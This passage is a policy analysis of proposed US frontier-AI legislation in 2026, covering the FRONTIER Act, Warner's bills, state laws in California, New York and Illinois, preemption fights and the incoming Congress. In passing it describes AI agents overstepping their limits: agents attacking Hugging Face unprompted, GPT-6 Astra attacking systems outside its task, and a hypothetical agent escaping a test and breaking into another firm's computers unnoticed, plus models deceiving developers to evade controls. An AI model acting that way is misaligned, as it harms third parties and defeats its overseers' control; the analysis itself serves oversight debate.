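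That capacity is small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too little for systematic assessment. METR alone raised more than four times as much in commitments in six months. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act they introduced in July has no such provision, and its fee on large developers would cover only the cost of registering them. Unless Congress provides the money separately, the department would depend heavily on the private assessors it is meant to supervise.

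### The proposals compared

The table combines Warner's two bills and marks which bill each entry comes from. A dash means the point is unknown, which is different from "none".

| | FRONTIER Act | Warner's bills | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Cantwell's outline | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of models with certain capabilities (July) | AI companies | Developers of models that could cause catastrophic harm | Frontier developers |
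| Who examines | Auditors and licensed assessors | NSA (July) | – | Government and independent experts | Evaluators on a Commerce registry |
| When | Audit every year; assessor's report at least every six months | 21 days before release (July); 45 days (September) | – | Before release and continually | – |
| What is reported | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Incidents, within 30 days or 72 hours (September) | – | Material risks and serious incidents | Imminent threats, within 72 hours |
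| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody (July) | Federal government | A failed audit would bar release | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | At least $100,000 a day (July) | – | – | – |

Other members of Congress are pursuing different measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on superintelligence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have NIST write guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents.

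### One developer, from training to an incident

Suppose a company has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. Both figures put it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Suppose also that the Act and Warner's September bill have become law and taken effect, and that both cover the company's next model, which will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

Training begins on 1 January. The company needs no permission for this model, but it must already have registered with the Commerce Department, published a framework and hired an auditor and an assessor. The assessor can ask to see the training records.

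On 1 March the assessor reports that the company does not monitor its agents during hacking tests, the same gap that OpenAI had. The company has until 15 March to describe what it will do about this. The assessor then has a week to judge the reply. By 31 March the company must send Commerce a response that includes the assessor's opinion, and publish the original report with any permitted redactions.

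If the company's framework already commits it to such monitoring, failing to provide the monitoring is a violation that can cost up to $1 million a day. The company's revenue averages about $5.5 million a day, so a single continuing violation could cost up to 18 percent of its revenue. For a company with $100 billion a year in revenue, the same fine would be less than 0.4 percent. If the framework includes no such commitment, the company must respond to the recommendation, but the bill does not clearly require the company to follow it.

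Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Warner's bill would require it to provide access by 17 April. Government testers might find that the model attacks systems outside its assigned task, as the British institute did with GPT-6 Astra. They would be less likely to learn that on 20 May an agent escaped from a test inside the company and entered another firm's computers, unnoticed by anyone at the company. The model would go on sale on schedule, and the company would publish its FRONTIER Act report the same day.

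Staff discover the escape on 10 June. The FRONTIER Act gives the company 72 hours to report once it has enough facts to believe that a critical safety incident occurred, so the report is due by 13 June, 24 days after the escape. The company has not missed the deadline by failing to notice the escape sooner. If Warner's deadline also ran from discovery, it would fall on 13 June or 10 July, depending on how serious the incident was.

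The company's lawyers might argue that no report is due. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it does no harm. The company could reply that it never lost control, because its staff could have switched the agent off at any time. That reply is weak because the staff did not know the agent had escaped, but it could be enough to start a lawsuit.

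Suppose the assessor decides on 16 June that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If on 20 June the Secretary orders the company to suspend the model, the company can request a hearing by 30 June and must receive a decision within 30 days of its request. The first order expires by 4 August unless the Secretary issues a final one before then.

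If all the company's revenue came from this model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $250 million. That is a large loss if the alarm is false, which is why the bill requires the Secretary to justify a final order in writing. The Secretary would probably issue no order, because one break-in falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The government would then have received a prompt report, and the company would decide whether to keep selling the model.

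Without the assessor, even the report might have been the company's own account of its mistake. No government tester would have seen the model before customers did without pre-release access. The two bills cover different failures and could work together, although the company would then have to comply with both.

Warner's July bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day. If the company had ignored the access requirement and sold its model for nine days, the minimum fine would have been $900,000, or about four hours of its revenue. A court could impose more, but a company in a close race might be willing to pay the minimum to launch early.

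### Challenges in court

Schiff fears that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision ending Chevron deference to agencies will let lawsuits tie up AI regulation. The decision still lets Congress reduce that risk by expressly giving an agency the power to settle a question. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

The FRONTIER Act sets the computing and spending thresholds in the statute and expressly requires Commerce to write the minimum requirements for frameworks. A court could overturn a final emergency order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. All such cases would go to one court in Washington, and filing a suit would not suspend the order.

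The company could challenge the first order, which can last 45 days, in court only on constitutional grounds. It would almost certainly have such a claim, since losing the use of a product for that long without ordinary judicial review raises a due process question.

Other parts of the bill are open to dispute. One clause gives Commerce the yearly audit report with the company's redactions, while another requires the company to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. A third lets the department make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", without specifying whether the rules apply to developers, assessors or both. If they apply to developers, Commerce could force a company to fix what an assessor finds, but if they apply only to assessors, a developer could acknowledge a finding without fixing it. Now that courts no longer apply Chevron deference, a judge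 would decide which reading is right, perhaps years after the assessor's warning.

Warner's July bill covers models based on what they can do, so it would not become outdated as training grew more efficient. But whether a model has a given capability depends on the test, and two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. A developer could go to court with its own results and argue that the law did not apply to its model.

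## Why Congress has passed no law, and what may change in 2027

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, although leading members of both parties said they wanted a law. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress all year, so any bill needed their support, but they disagreed among themselves.

### The president and the speaker

Trump came out against regulation on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for it in his essay. In a post that WLRN quoted, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In the economic models of AI races, a company may welcome a rule that slows it down if the rule also slows its rivals.

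The same day, Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), this suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that after his lunch with the executives on 29 September, he named the Justice Department and the FBI as existing regulators. Those agencies can investigate a break-in, but neither can require a company to monitor its tests. Prosecutors would also struggle with a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access and nobody had told the agents to attack.

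Despite his opposition, Trump has said he favours kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He might therefore sign a narrow bill but not a broad one.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, largely controls which bills the House votes on. The day before the accord, he said the country should not "hyper-regulate" AI or it would lose the race to China, as The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reported. After the White House lunch, he praised the companies' statement of principles and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The House had little time to do more, because it sat for only one week after Amodei's essay before leaving until the midterm elections.

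Some Republicans object to regulation on principle. Representative Ralph Norman said "I'm for limited government" in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, and Representative Roger Williams wanted to see how private companies would compete first. Others want binding rules. Senator Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race.

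### Stalled talks and two blocked bills

The best hope for a law in 2026 was the bill that Thune was negotiating with Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar, a Democrat. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the text. Any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

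Democrats had doubts about the draft too. Warner told Reuters that much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened, and said, "We can't wait to have an incident." His criticism was a little harsh, because in the version Reuters had described the same week, the Commerce Department could send government auditors to test companies' products. But the text was still changing, and Warner would not endorse it as a first step.

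Two senators tried to avoid the negotiations by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once without a recorded vote. A single objection stops the bill, so the procedure works badly for contentious legislation.

The first attempt came on 16 September, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would meet most of Paul's objection.

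On 29 September, Warner tried to pass the bill to create an AI Safety Board, but Cruz objected. According to Roll Call, Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or "in a closed manner".

The complaint about haste had some merit, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have passed it without a committee hearing. Warner replied that the bill was as "pared down" as possible and that every senator he had spoken to wanted to do something. Schatz, a co-sponsor, made a version of Schiff's argument about the profit motive, asking whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would regulate themselves or maximise their value.

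The Senate did not vote on the bill, so Cruz's objection did not show that most senators opposed it. Even without his objection, the House and the president would have had to agree before the bill could become law. Warner promised to keep pushing for it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

Congress had also spent years studying AI without acting. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed-door forums with technology executives and other experts. They led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Congress did little with it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure because the press and public never learned why they should want legislation. Schumer blamed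 Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Warner explained the inaction in the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

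California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

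New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two laws do not.

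These laws already do part of what Schiff wants from Congress, but California's has a large gap. It counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, which appears to exclude the attack on Hugging Face. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

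Enforcement has barely begun, and New York's law is not yet in force. The most prominent state action is California's suit against OpenAI. California's new law, SB 53, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but ordinary consumer law also forbids deception, so winning on the claim that OpenAI misled the public would not necessarily prove that SB 53 works.

The AEI report favors starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency alone does not stop a company from weakening its framework.

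### One national rule or many

The administration wants a single federal standard in place of state laws. In a statement quoted by Maui Now, the White House said that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and the country's ability to lead in AI. Another argument for a national rule is that a company sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rule for people who never elected its legislature. Foreign competition and national security are also federal matters.

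However, the state laws conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. A company that must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It would still face different definitions, forms and regulators, and the burden would grow if 20 more states passed their own laws.

The Senate has already rejected one ban on state AI regulation, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Senator Warner's office still cites that defeat. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. But Semafor also attributes the ban's failure to opposition among Republicans, so the dispute has never been purely partisan.

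In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit their access to some federal funds, according to Mollenkamp in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding limits. Schatz and other Democratic senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to block the order.

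In March, Schiff objected to preemption mainly because Congress could override state laws and then fail to agree on a replacement, leaving the public without the protection it had. The 2025 ban would have removed that protection without setting a federal safety standard for frontier models in exchange.

His argument is weaker against a bill that creates federal rules and overrides state ones, because the question then is whether the federal rules are better. Schiff has said that regulation must not bypass "important" state laws, so he could still accept a bill that overrides others.

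The Senate negotiators were considering such a trade. According to Reuters, part of their draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Even this limited override could remove much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which are mostly about the catastrophic risks the draft was meant to address. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), twenty organisations asked instead for a federal minimum that states may exceed.

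By 4 December lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Preemption is the obvious thing to bargain over, because many Republicans and companies want one national rule and Democrats want a rule with force. But Democrats who give up California's law for a federal one have to trust the Trump administration to enforce it.

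### Who is asking for what

OpenAI and Anthropic want federal regulation, but other signatories of the accord are less keen. Mint reported that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

The groups that signed the ARI letter want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and they want independent audits to be compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would meet the first demand only in part, because each company would still write its own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements. The signatories include Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so support for these demands extends beyond people who study AI risk.

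Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. But getting a pause through Congress would require a law or something close to one, so Congress would still have to act quickly.

Opponents of regulation also differ in their concerns. Trump and Johnson fear losing the AI race to China, while Paul worries that regulation would cover ordinary software. A well-drafted threshold that excludes such software could satisfy Paul, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks any delay in frontier AI development helps China.

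### What the public thinks

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". The poll coincided with that month's alarm over AI safety, so some of this concern may fade. The question also didn't cover who should slow AI down, so someone who answered "too fast" might want a federal law, a voluntary pause or fewer chatbots at work.

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The survey predates the incidents of 2026. It supports Schiff's premise that people do not trust the companies, but suggests that many would also doubt his remedy, federal oversight.

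Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This figure is harder to interpret because it combines two issues. Data centres had become the subject of local disputes over electricity bills, water and land, and a voter angry about a power bill may have no opinion on embedded monitors.

Congress can learn from polls that inaction may be unpopular, but not whether monitors would prevent a disaster. Few people outside Washington have had reason to compare the FRONTIER Act with Warner's bill. Respondents might also answer differently if a question mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China.

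### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November midterm elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. They gained nine Senate seats, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Any bill not enacted by 3 January will expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bills.

The change removes one obstacle, since Johnson will no longer decide what the House considers. Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, is due to replace him as speaker. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats and have chosen Schumer to lead them, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). They also elected Schatz, a sponsor of the bill that Cruz blocked in September, to the second most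 senior leadership post.

Van Hollen had promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation in his first 100 days as leader. This would have included mandatory independent evaluations and a law on companies' liability for risks from models they never meant to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Schumer's office has made a vaguer promise of an "ambitious AI agenda" from January.

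Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. In September, Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked for a select committee on AI, a special Senate panel. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the same request in November, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House.

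The incoming chairs of existing committees were less enthusiastic about a select committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and that Bernie Sanders did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from the current committees made "no sense". Under the proposals from Luján and Van Hollen, those committees would keep their existing work. A select committee could build expertise and hold public hearings, but bills would still have to go through Commerce and the other existing committees. Setting it up might also use some of the time Democrats want to spend passing a law.

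Schiff will be in the majority but probably won't have a central role in drafting AI legislation. He sits on the Judiciary Committee, which deals with antitrust and copyright, and not on the Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over most of the frontier AI bills. New committee assignments could change that. His two bills, on sharing threat information and disclosing training material, fit Judiciary's work.

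He has also worked with Republicans whose votes Democrats will need, including Banks and John Curtis of Utah on those two bills. In April he and Curtis co-sponsored a bill by Cruz and Schatz that would give parents control over children's use of chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). During the summer he joined Warner and three other Democrats in a letter questioning the administration's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026). He may be most useful in finding Republican support for monitors, though none of these Republicans has endorsed his version.

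### Sixty votes and a veto

Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be 'Mr Veto'* explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome the filibuster, the minority's power to prolong debate. If all the Democrats agree, they will need four Republicans. Getting four is plausible for AI safety, since Hawley, Kennedy and even Thune support some kind of rule.

Schumer has said Democrats may also use reconciliation, which allows certain budget bills to pass by a simple majority. Because the rules largely limit these bills to taxes and spending, Congress could use one to properly fund the small federal office that tests frontier models, but probably not to require companies to admit monitors.

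Either kind of bill would then go to Trump. Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026) reports that he promised to veto what Democrats send him but described the threat as a way to start negotiations. He mentioned healthcare and immigration. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every senator voting, that means 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. Trump has vetoed 12 bills in his two terms and Congress has overridden him once, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy* (2026).

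The bill that became law over Trump's veto was the yearly defence authorisation, which suggests another way to pass AI rules. Democrats could attach them to a defence or spending bill that Trump does not want to lose, since a president must accept or reject a bill whole. Senate Republicans would have to agree, and the rules would probably need to be narrow.

A law would also depend on who enforces it. Outlook India notes that the Supreme Court, in Trump v. Slaughter, allowed Trump to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Democrats who hope to protect an AI Safety Board from the president may be unable to do so. That makes Cruz's preference for judges more attractive than it looked in September, because a president cannot remove judges for their decisions.

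Democratic-led committees will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. This requires neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. A Senate committee could demand the audit reports that the accord leaves with company boards and question the auditors under oath. But it would have to know what to ask for, a company could resist in court, and inquiries into Nvidia's chip exports will compete for attention. Although a subpoena cannot make a company change how it tests a model, it could give Congress its first look at the results of the audits promised for the end of December.
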